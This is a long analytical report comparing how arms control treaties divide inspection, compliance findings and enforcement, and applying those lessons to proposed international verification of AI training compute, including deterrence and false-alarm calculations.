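# Separating inspection from enforcement in verification regimes, from arms control to AI

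## Inspection, judgment and enforcement: what there is to separate

A verification regime is the rules, bodies and procedures that parties to an agreement use to check that each of them keeps it. Most experience with verification comes from arms control, where inspectors have counted missiles, monitored uranium stocks and visited chemical plants for decades. Researchers have recently begun to design similar checks for artificial intelligence (AI), both for the data centres where companies train large models and for the companies themselves. The parties to every such regime have to decide whether inspectors should also have the power to punish violations, or work for those who do.

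Suppose inspectors enter a data centre and find an AI training run that an agreement forbids. They might declare the violation and act on it on the spot, or they might only send a file to a board of governments that meets four times a year. To compare arrangements like these, it helps to consider inspection, judgment and enforcement separately.

### Five steps from evidence to penalty

1. Collect evidence, on site or by remote monitoring. This is inspection, and the body whose staff do it is the inspectorate.
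2. Assess the evidence: work out what it shows and which innocent explanations remain.
3. Make a compliance finding, a formal judgment that a party has or has not met an obligation.
4. Decide on a response.
5. Carry the response out.

The last two steps make up enforcement, which means imposing a penalty or using force in response to a violation, such as fines, sanctions, seizure or military action. A body that can make a finding but cannot enforce it has to pass it to one that can, which is called a referral.

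An invented case shows how much can happen between the first step and the last. Thirty states have agreed that anyone training an AI model with more than a set amount of compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or the calculation they perform) must first declare the run and let inspectors monitor it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses a version of this rule between the United States and China as its test case, but the other details here are invented. A company in one of the thirty states owns a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and has declared that it uses them to run a chatbot for customers.

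On a routine visit, the inspectors count the chips, copy the power records and talk to technicians. The count is right, but the power records are odd. The load should dip at night, when customers are asleep, and it has not done so for seven weeks.

Analysts at headquarters consider what else could produce a flat load. A long scientific simulation could, and when asked, the company says it rented the chips out for climate modelling. The analysts have the company repeat a sample of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and the results do not match. Their best estimate is that the hidden run was twice the permitted size, but the margin of error just includes the limit. One member state offers supporting intelligence but will not reveal how it obtained it.

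The file then goes to a board of member states, which must decide how much certainty is enough. No instrument can settle that. *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while Washington was asking for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a seismologist's calculation. The board must also decide whether to blame the company, the customer who rented the chips, or the host government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reporting duties could help, since a government looks complicit if it was well placed to notice a violation on its own territory and did not report it. After some weeks the board finds the host state in breach.

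It has no power to punish, so it refers the finding to the member states that make AI chips. Their options range from demanding a pause at the data centre, through sanctions and export controls, to cyber or physical attack. They decide to halt chip exports until the run stops. Customs officers in three countries then hold the shipments, though only two of the countries act promptly. The customs officers rely entirely on what the inspectors saw, but the inspectors themselves have punished nobody.

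### What "verification" means

Writers divide this chain in different places. Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, says arms control professionals use "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political-level judgment on whether a party complies. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, he concedes that popular usage calls both "verification". The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), by a panel of government experts, also combines the two, defining verification as the collection, collation and analysis of information in order to reach a judgment on compliance. It adds that states have ultimate responsibility for the judgment, even where an international body has the mandate to verify. Baker and colleagues use "verification" to mean detecting parties that break the rules, and do not include penalties in it.

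From here on, "verification" refers only to the first three steps. Where the difference between looking and judging matters, this report uses "inspection" for looking and "compliance finding" for judging.

Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, a study of the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, prefers to treat compliance and enforcement as a continuum. This is a reasonable objection to drawing any line before enforcement. In her example, a state that admits international officials to its prisons under a treaty is complying with the treaty, but one could equally say that the officials are enforcing it. She also counts public naming and shaming among the "hard" measures of enforcement. This report uses a narrower meaning for convenience, since without it nobody could ask whether to separate inspection from enforcement. But she has a point about publicity,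 because an inspectorate that may publish its findings has a small power to punish, even if its statute gives it none.

### What inspectors could look at in AI

Proposals for AI inspectors began with chips, which are the easiest thing to inspect because they are physical objects in large buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing.

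Training runs are harder to check. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking that declarations of compute use are accurate and the declared uses are within the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The flat power load was a sign of undeclared use in a declared building. If the company had put its run in a building nobody knew about, a routine visit would have found nothing.

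Inspectors could also examine the finished model through a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a weapon. The rule itself may be flawed, because a model can stay under a limit on training compute, or score below a threshold on a test, and still pose the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

Finally, auditors could check a company's safety practices, such as whether it monitors its models as promised. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors to do this. It imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* (2026). An auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. The accord therefore covers the early steps of the chain and leaves the last two to the company.

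These targets differ in how much sensitive information an inspection reveals. Baker and colleagues regard the ownership of chips as only moderately sensitive. Records of how a company uses its chips are more sensitive because they contain the trained models and algorithms, which are most of what a rival would want to steal.

### Three kinds of separation

People who call for inspectors to be "independent" may have any of three things in mind.

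Legal separation means that the inspectorate has no power to punish. Organisational separation means that its staff, funds and chain of command are independent of whoever enforces. Separation of information means that evidence gathered for verification may be used only for that purpose. A sanctions committee may still act on proof of a violation, but an air force may not use the inspectors' floor plans to pick targets.

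A regime can have one of these kinds of separation without the others. Ifft writes that under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, an inspection team could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This legal separation was strict, but the American inspectors worked for the same government that would judge the Soviet Union's compliance and choose the response. There was no organisational separation, and neither side claimed there was.

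Conversely, an inspecting body could be independent of every government and still hold the power to punish, which is less far-fetched for AI than it was for missiles. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof hardware that would verify compliance by blocking forbidden work on the chip, so the same device would also enforce the rule. If an international body with its own budget and career staff controlled that hardware, all five steps could become one, with no board meeting in between. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such enforcement action, which would in effect restore the fourth step.

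Information can leak even when inspectors have no enforcement powers. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, could not punish Iraq, but still faced the charge that national intelligence services were using its access for their own ends. Information can also be protected without separating inspection from enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would screen a company's code and pass on only the findings that bear on compliance. The company's trade secrets would be just as safe if those findings went to a regulator with the power to fine it. The United Nations panel suggested a lower-tech approach for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, usually at another party's request. It advised states to practise managing inspectors' access so that a visit could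 demonstrate compliance without exposing unrelated secrets.

### The dispute

Those who favour separation argue that a government will more readily admit inspectors who cannot punish it, that staff will speak more freely to them, and that the rest of the world will more easily believe a finding from a body with no stake in the penalty. On the first two points, Ifft reports from his experience as a practitioner that inspectors' work in the field was less confrontational because they did not use the word "violation". He gives no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured this.

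Two episodes provide more specific evidence on credibility. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, the so-called Yellow Rain, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince others. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, writes that many American allies concluded that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. Ifft draws a similar lesson from the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, arguing that most of the world now trusts a respected international body over any single country. Both episodes discredit evidence from a government with an interest in the outcome. They therefore support organisational separation, but are of little help in deciding whether an independent inspectorate should have the power to fine.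 Independence also does not guarantee clear evidence. The United Nations sent its own experts to investigate Yellow Rain in 1982, and their results were ambiguous. Roberts suggests, more cynically, that some allies may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

The case against separation goes back to the American strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. A year later, in an article that Roberts quotes at length, Iklé wrote that "detecting violations is not enough." If the injured side responds only by restoring the military position that would have existed without the treaty, a cheat who escapes notice comes out ahead, and one who is caught is no worse off than before. Iklé described the cheat's view of this bargain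 as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The United Nations panel agreed that deterrence needs "clear and assured consequences".

Some also argue that the threat of punishment persuades governments to admit inspectors. A government with something to hide has little reason to admit people who can only write reports, but more reason if refusal will bring sanctions or bombing. Roberts cites Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States in the North Korean nuclear crisis of the 1990s and credited sanctions with moving the leadership in Pyongyang towards the decisions Washington wanted. Gallucci's account carries some weight because he took part in the negotiations, but he had a policy to defend, so it doesn't settle the question.

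Part of the disagreement is about why states keep agreements. Dunworth describes two schools. One holds that states comply only when doing so directly serves their interest, so a regime without strong penalties is nearly worthless. The other holds that states also comply because they care about their reputation and the international system, and because their officials have come to believe in the rules, so it puts more faith in help and encouragement. It seems realistic to expect a few determined cheats among many willing parties, and a regime designed for that mix has to include both penalties and support.

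Even so, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Iklé showed that somebody must be ready to punish violations, but not that it must be the inspectors. His argument counts against separation only if findings lose their force when one body passes them to another, through delay, vetoes or lack of interest. That danger is real, because international law has no supreme authority that can impose sanctions when a state breaks a treaty. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and neither had acted when Ifft wrote two years later.

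A government that expects an honest inspection report to lead to sanctions has good reason to obstruct the visit, even if a different body imposes the sanctions. This is a gap in the argument for separation, which assumes that the inspected party will treat the inspector differently from the enforcer who later reads the report. Taking the power to punish away from inspectors may therefore do little to reduce obstruction, unless the government also believes that the enforcer might read the report and decide not to act.

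## Allocating the powers: how existing treaties divide them

Arms control treaties have allocated the five steps in several ways over the past century. After the First World War, the Allies sent commissions of officers into Germany to check that it was disarming as the Treaty of Versailles required. From 1988, Washington and Moscow inspected each other under three nuclear treaties: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and New START. Two standing organisations inspect on behalf of most of the world's governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for chemicals. A third would send inspectors if the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions,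 entered into force.

| Regime | Collect evidence | Assess it | Make the finding | Decide on a response | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles commissions, 1920–1927 | Allied officers (Articles 203–205) | The commissions | Allied governments, on the commissions' reports | Allied governments | Allied armies, by occupation (Articles 428–430) |
| INF, START, New START | Each side's inspectors and satellites | Each side's analysts | Each government for itself | Each government, usually after talks in a joint commission | Each government, up to withdrawal from the treaty |
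| IAEA | Agency inspectors, with tips from states | The Secretariat | Board of Governors (Statute, Article XII.C) | The Board for minor penalties, the Security Council for sanctions | Mostly member states |
| OPCW | The Technical Secretariat | The Technical Secretariat | Executive Council and Conference (Articles VIII and XII) | The Conference, or the United Nations in grave cases | Mostly member states |
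| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Monitoring stations, and inspectors if the Executive Council agrees | The International Data Centre and individual states | Each state, and the Executive Council after an on-site inspection (Article IV) | The Conference, or the United Nations (Article V) | Mostly member states |

No inspectorate in the table commands troops or can impose sanctions on its own authority. The regimes differ in how close the inspectors come to making the finding on compliance, and in whether the governments that punish violations also employ the inspectors.

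### Versailles: the victors inspect and punish

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000, abolished its general staff and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Article 203 created Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, navy and air force, and Article 205 allowed them to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. The Allies already had a means of punishment because their troops occupied the Rhineland. Under Article 429, the troops would leave in stages if Germany kept the treaty.

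The threat of further occupation worked for a while. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) recount in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the Allies threatened at a 1920 conference in Spa to occupy more territory unless Germany reduced its army and ended compulsory service. Germany quickly met most of their demands. It accepted an ultimatum over disarmament and reparations the following year, and its army destroyed nearly all its tanks, armoured cars and heavy artillery. A commission that could only write reports would probably have achieved less in a country where most people thought the treaty illegitimate.

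The inspectors' daily work went less well. The Allies had asked for a German liaison committee to coordinate visits, and its first head was a Prussian general strongly opposed to the treaty. Liaison officers blocked or delayed access, often citing safety, and the Germans nearly always knew about surprise inspections in advance. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had not paid its reparations, and for most of that year Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors. The dispute over reparations interrupted disarmament inspections because the same governments supplied the inspectors.

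Much of the evasion took place abroad, where the commissions had no right to inspect. The arms manufacturer Krupp developed artillery and tanks in Sweden and the Netherlands, which may not have broken the letter of the treaty. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Inside Germany, the general staff survived under the name "Troops Office", and Krupp's designers called their new tanks "tractors".

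Even so, in December 1924, just before the Allies were due to leave the northern Rhineland, the commissions reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers, held excess weapons and had not reorganised its police. The governments that received this report had an army there. They kept it there for another year and then withdrew it at the end of January 1926, with several of the violations unresolved.

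By then Germany had signed the Locarno Pact, a security treaty with its western neighbours, and neither London nor Paris wanted to reopen the matter. Many in Britain had long thought the Versailles terms too harsh. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the evasions at length in parliament, to no effect. Koch and colleagues write that the Allies already knew about most of them. A month later the Allies disbanded the commissions and left further investigation to the League of Nations, which never investigated. Hitler renounced the disarmament clauses in March 1935.

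Under the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies could both detect violations and punish them, but they still gave up. This is evidence against the idea that combining the two powers guarantees a response. Versailles is an imperfect test, however, because the victors imposed the treaty on Germany without negotiating with it. A neutral inspectorate would have met much of the same resentment.

Koch and colleagues compare the case with three later ones and conclude that the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement for a party that never wanted the agreement. They also suspect that in Germany the threat increased resentment in the longer term. As they acknowledge, all four cases involve violations, so they provide little evidence of how often threats prevent cheating.

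### Washington and Moscow: each side judges the other

Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement, which lasted thirteen years and had a Soviet counterpart at a plant in Utah. Both sides also used their own satellites and other intelligence systems, known as national technical means, to check compliance.

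The INF Treaty, START and New START created no independent body to judge disputes. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each government analysed the data and decided for itself whether the other side was complying. The two sides could discuss their concerns in the Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty, Article XIII), the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (START, Article XV) and the Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START, Article XII). These were forums for negotiation and could not overrule either government. If talks failed, a government could withdraw from the treaty.

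An inspection team recorded an "ambiguity" and left the word "violation" to its government, both to keep relations calmer on site and because there was a limit to what inspectors could know. Ifft points out that a judgment may require information from all sources, not just what a team can see at one place and time. Suppose a team at a missile base finds a container it cannot identify. Whether the container breaks the treaty may depend on satellite images of another base, or on intercepted messages that nobody has shown the team. It may also depend on what the negotiators meant by a particular word. Some disputes over the Limited Test Ban Treaty depended on the word "debris", because its Russian counterpart had a slightly different meaning and both texts were equally valid.

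The milder word also left room for a settlement. According to Podvig and Woolf, most issues that reached the commissions were technical, and the two sides could resolve them with an explanation or a change of procedure. Ifft reports that the START commission had issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements by 2005. Issues are harder to resolve this way once a government has formally accused the other side of cheating. Washington did sometimes allege a "violation", but it did so in the State Department's annual compliance report to Congress.

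The Krasnoyarsk radar shows what could happen next. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction in Siberia, in a location the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. It raised the matter in the treaty's commission in 1983 and made the accusation publicly in 1984. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value. They also note that the accusation helped the Reagan administration defend its own missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the same treaty. Washington therefore had an interest in the verdict, but the accusation was correct, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. An accuser's interest doesn't make the accusation false, but it does make others harder to persuade, as Yellow Rain showed.

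### The IAEA and the OPCW: inspectors report and governments decide

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors, so a state does not have to admit a rival's officers or rely on their word. Governments still decide whether a state has violated its obligations, but they now do so as a group.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

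The rules therefore let IAEA inspectors use a stronger word than American and Soviet inspectors could. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) write in *Compliance and Enforcement* that, in practice, the Secretariat has some flexibility in how it presents a case and the Board in how it adjudicates. They mention breaches by Egypt and South Korea that were never labelled "non-compliance".

The Board also has a few penalties of its own. If a state does not correct its noncompliance, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights under Article XIX. These measures will worry only a state that values the assistance or its membership. For stronger penalties, the Board depends on the Security Council, which can impose obligations on states that the IAEA cannot.

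Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat tells the Executive Council about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it could not clear up with the state concerned. This wording is close to that of the bilateral treaties, even though the inspectors work for an international body. The Council, again a group of member states, can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails, the conference of all members can suspend its rights under Article XII or recommend collective measures, and it takes the most serious cases to the United Nations. Member states loosened the restriction on the inspectors in 2018 by empowering the Secretariat to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria.

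A standing inspectorate is most useful to states that could not check compliance alone. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, is supposed to judge technical claims about Iran. He thinks international organisations are well placed to make such judgments, although the United States has generally maintained that they should not. He says the United States has welcomed their work when it supported American conclusions and belittled it otherwise.

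The inspectorates are less independent in collecting evidence than in assessing it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), IAEA inspectors search for secret nuclear sites using their own limited information and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Revill and colleagues add that parties other than the IAEA were the first to detect significant past violations of its safeguards agreements. An organisation may also lack information that a state has withheld for good reasons. Ifft concludes that the organisation may know enough to find a state in non-compliance, but should be careful about certifying compliance.

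### The test-ban treaty: analysis without a verdict

The test-ban treaty separates assessing evidence from judging it especially clearly. It provides for a network of 337 facilities to detect seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The International Data Centre in Vienna processes the results and sends them to governments. Under the treaty's Protocol, the centre can screen out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear, but states make the final judgment on any event.

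One reason is that the data may not settle the matter. Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but not whether it was nuclear or a large chemical one, and radioactive traces from an underground test may never reach a detector. Governments had already learned to be careful with such evidence under the earlier Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of tests. The seismic data from Soviet tests were clear enough, but it was hard to work out the size of the explosions from them, and Ifft thinks that some of the resulting accusations may not have been warranted.

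The United States and a few other states could analyse the raw data themselves, but many countries wanted help from the centre. It therefore offers free expert technical analysis to any member that asks, and each government is supposed to reach its own conclusion. It is doubtful that many small states would, since a government without seismologists might adopt the view of an ally that has them.

Any party could request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, and could support the request with its own intelligence as well as the centre's data. Under Article IV, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve the inspection. The Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty, and under Article V member states could suspend the offender's rights or take the case to the United Nations. Much of the monitoring system already operates, but Mayhew, Bernstein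 and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, point out that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Nobody knows how governments would vote on a real, contested case.

### How common each arrangement is

These well-known regimes may not be typical. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, has compiled a database of 128 arms control agreements. It reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, so for many of them the question of who should inspect never arose.

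In April 2026 about 60 professionals, researchers and students worked with the data at a two-day event held by the Centre. Two analyses from the event examined 99 "verified compliance mechanisms" in agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Each mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance, so one treaty can contain several. Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three types by who inspects: the parties themselves, an organisation created by the agreement, or an existing one.

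In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%) and in 53% of the multilateral ones. An organisation created by the treaty inspects in 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an outside organisation in the remaining 21%. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements in the sample, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33.

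The pattern is different for challenge inspections. Institutional bodies (the two kinds of organisation together) account for only 21% of all mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 that provide for a challenge. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when one party suspects another. That is plausible, but 13 is a small number. A simpler explanation is that rival powers with military secrets may have been unwilling to give each other a right to search suspected sites. A treaty right to a challenge inspection may also go unused. As of 2019, no state had used the challenge procedure under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

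Both analyses classify mechanisms by who inspects, which is only the first of the five steps, so they cannot show whether separating inspection from enforcement made any difference. They also cannot show whether an arrangement worked, because they count a mechanism the same way whether it caught every violation or none.

More elaborate scoring has the same limitation. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored treaties out of 100 on design features such as the depth of access and the independence of inspectors. START scored highest with 58.69, followed by New START with 56.84 and the INF Treaty with 53.74. The INF Treaty nevertheless collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of violations. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political conditions, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks. Those conditions may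 also explain much of how well the treaties worked.

### The main options and how they fail

The designers of a new regime can give all five steps to one group of governments, as the Allies did at Versailles. The group can then readily threaten a violator without referring the case to an outside body. This arrangement typically fails when the governments lose interest or quarrel over another issue. The warning sign is a correct report of violations followed by a concession, as happened between December 1924 and January 1926.

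If there are only two main parties and each has something the other wants to inspect, they can inspect each other. Each can then check the evidence with its own people, and neither has to accept an outside judge. But they can deadlock, because no one has authority over both governments. The INF Treaty's on-site inspections had already ended when Washington publicly accused Moscow in 2014 of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and the treaty's commission could not resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such concerns early and in private, because public accusations tend to become fixed positions. Such an arrangement is likely to run into trouble once the two sides stop using the commission to look for a solution.

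Mutual inspection becomes hard to organise among many parties, so a standing inspectorate that reports to a board of governments is more practical. Its findings are also harder to dismiss as one rival's propaganda. The weak point is the handover from inspectors to political bodies, because the board may soften the finding or the Security Council may ignore it. Signs of this include repeated reports on the same state without any decision and a growing reluctance to use the word "non-compliance".

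A shared data centre that gives no verdict requires the least of governments, so states that would never submit to a foreign judge may accept it. It also gives smaller countries evidence that only a few powers could otherwise collect. The likely failure is that governments accept the same data but draw opposite conclusions, and no one is authorised to say who is right.

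## Working out what separation gains and what it costs

Separating inspectors from enforcers may make violations easier to detect but less likely to be punished. The treaty record cannot show which effect is larger, because nobody knows how many violations inspectors missed. A short calculation shows what the answer depends on.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a government would gain G by breaking an agreement. Inspectors detect the violation with probability d, and once they have detected it, other governments punish it with probability r. The punishment costs the violator L. The violator gains G and expects to lose d × r × L, so cheating does not pay when

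d × r × L > G

The chance that a violation is punished is the chance that inspectors detect it multiplied by the chance that governments act on their report, so a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. Inspectors who catch nine violations in ten will deter hardly anyone if governments ignore nearly everything they report.

Under the invented agreement, thirty states must declare large AI training runs. If a host government values hiding a run at 30 and its chip imports at 100, it expects to lose by cheating when d × r exceeds 0.30.

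| Regime | d | r | d × r | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inspectorate, weak follow-up | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | No |
| Merged inspectorate that loses access | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | No |
| Separate inspectorate, consequences agreed in advance | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Yes |

These numbers are illustrative, and each result depends on a different assumption. The first regime fails because governments act on only three findings in ten. If they acted on four, it would succeed. The second fails because governments shut out inspectors who can punish them, which cuts detection from 0.8 to 0.3. It would just succeed at 0.34. The third succeeds because governments settled the penalties before anyone cheated. The table assumes that this raises r to 0.5 and reduces access only slightly. If r were 0.4, cheating would be worthwhile again.

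The merged inspectorate comes closer to deterring violations than the separate one with weak follow-up. Merging helps whenever it multiplies r by more than it divides d, and here r triples while d falls by a factor of 2.7. So the same formula can lead someone who expects governments to tolerate tough inspectors to the opposite conclusion. But an r of 0.9 is optimistic, given how the Allies responded to German violations in the 1920s.

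Raising the penalty L to 130 would make all three regimes deter if the other quantities stayed the same, but they may not. Governments will hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty on evidence that might be wrong, and the inspected state will have more reason to obstruct. G can rise too. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, points out that the threat of military action may give a state a reason to develop weapons in secret, to deter whoever is making the threat.

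### False alarms

The formula also ignores what happens to the innocent. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, included them in an analysis for Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. They let x be the probability that the inspecting side responds to a real violation, and y the probability that it leaves a compliant state alone. They then ranked the four possible outcomes from the inspected state's point of view. Undetected cheating is best, with a value of 1, and a false accusation is worst, with a value of 0. Accepted compliance (V3) and detected cheating (V2) fall in between. A state does better by complying when

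x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1

Suppose V3 is 0.7 and V2 is 0.2, so that 0.8x + 0.7y must exceed 1. An inspecting side that responds to even the faintest evidence might have x = 0.95 but y = 0.3. The sum is then 0.97, and the state cheats, because a state that expects to be punished even if it complies loses little by cheating. An inspecting side that waits for near certainty might have y = 0.99 but x = 0.3. The sum is then 0.93, and the state also cheats. With x = 0.8 and y = 0.9, the sum is 1.27, and the state complies.

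False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose two of 200 data centres are breaking the rules, and a monitoring system detects 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. On average, it raises 1.8 true alarms (90% of 2) and 9.9 false ones (5% of 198), so only about 15% of its alarms are real. If every alarm automatically led to a penalty, more than five compliant sites would be penalised for each violator.

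The result depends mostly on how many violators there are. If 40 of the 200 sites were violating, the same system would raise 36 true alarms and 8 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be real. A system that works well when cheating is widespread can therefore be too unreliable to justify punishment once most parties comply.

A second test makes alarms much more reliable. If inspectors visit each flagged site and their visits have the same error rates as the first test, about 1.6 true alarms and 0.5 false ones remain, so roughly three in four are real. However, the two tests together detect 81% of violators instead of 90%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A climate simulation that produces a flat power load will look just as suspicious on a second power meter, so the follow-up has to examine something else. Lippitz and Strait saw short-notice inspections as this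 kind of follow-up. Satellites would raise the suspicion, and a visit could reduce the risk of a false accusation.

This is a strong argument against chips that block forbidden work without anyone reviewing the decision, but a weaker one for separate organisations, since one agency could have its own staff check an alarm before imposing a penalty. It also allows consequences agreed in advance, provided they follow a confirmed finding. War on the Rocks recommends graduated consequences for AI, such as enhanced inspection or suspending reciprocal market access. A mistaken extra inspection does far less damage than a mistaken embargo.

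### Access that reveals too much

Governments may have reasons other than cheating to refuse access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the main one the transparency–security trade-off, meaning that access that proves compliance also reveals information an attacker could use. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

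In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal between them requires monitoring that would probably reveal secret arming in time, but would not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. The need for transparency sets a minimum level of access, and the need for security sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

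In the compute example, when governments punish half of all detected violations, d has to exceed 0.6. If a state can safely grant only enough access for a d of 0.5, the agreement fails even though both sides would prefer it to a race. Without the security problem, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can grant more access until the other side is satisfied.

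Coe and Vaynman find that officials weighed this trade-off in several periods. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might disclose stocks of war material that had dwindled "to a dangerously low level". Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces, and the great powers never agreed to limit those forces. They did limit battleships, which took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor them.

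The trade-off eased during the talks on the INF Treaty, which banned the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes. It later suggested intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments came to regard the risk as mild and signed the treaty.

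A government that dislikes an agreement can also plead secrecy, so officials' warnings about the danger aren't conclusive. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders eventually decided their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The access a state will allow can also change with its politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, sometimes leads states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

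Organisational separation can ease the trade-off when the danger is that a rival's employees will pass what they see to their own government. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a third party full access and having it reveal only whether the state complies. A trusted third party might have helped Britain in the 1930s by reporting that British stocks were within the agreed limits without saying how far below them they were.

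Taking away the inspectors' power to punish would not by itself have helped Britain, because an inspector who cannot fine anyone can still tell his government that a depot is empty. The third party also has to be hard to penetrate, which UNSCOM reportedly was not, and both sides must believe that it would report any violation it found. If the accused state denies the finding, other governments will want to see the evidence, and an inspectorate that shows it to them reveals some of the information it promised to protect.

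In other cases the compliance report itself reveals sensitive information, whoever writes it. According to a War on the Rocks article on AI, a series of summary reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better tools. The article proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

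The problem is worse where permitted and forbidden work look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. War on the Rocks draws on their work to compare missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with a fermenter that might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector needs much more access to find out what the fermenter is making, and will see more trade secrets as a result. Large computing clusters fall somewhere between the two. They are easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

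### After detection: punish or repair

Better access raises only d. In his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé warned that a violator may be able to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction to a detected violation.

Iklé had already distinguished four consequences a detected violator might face: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions were useful mainly against cautious violators and hard to keep up, since the injured country often has other policies it does not want to put at risk.

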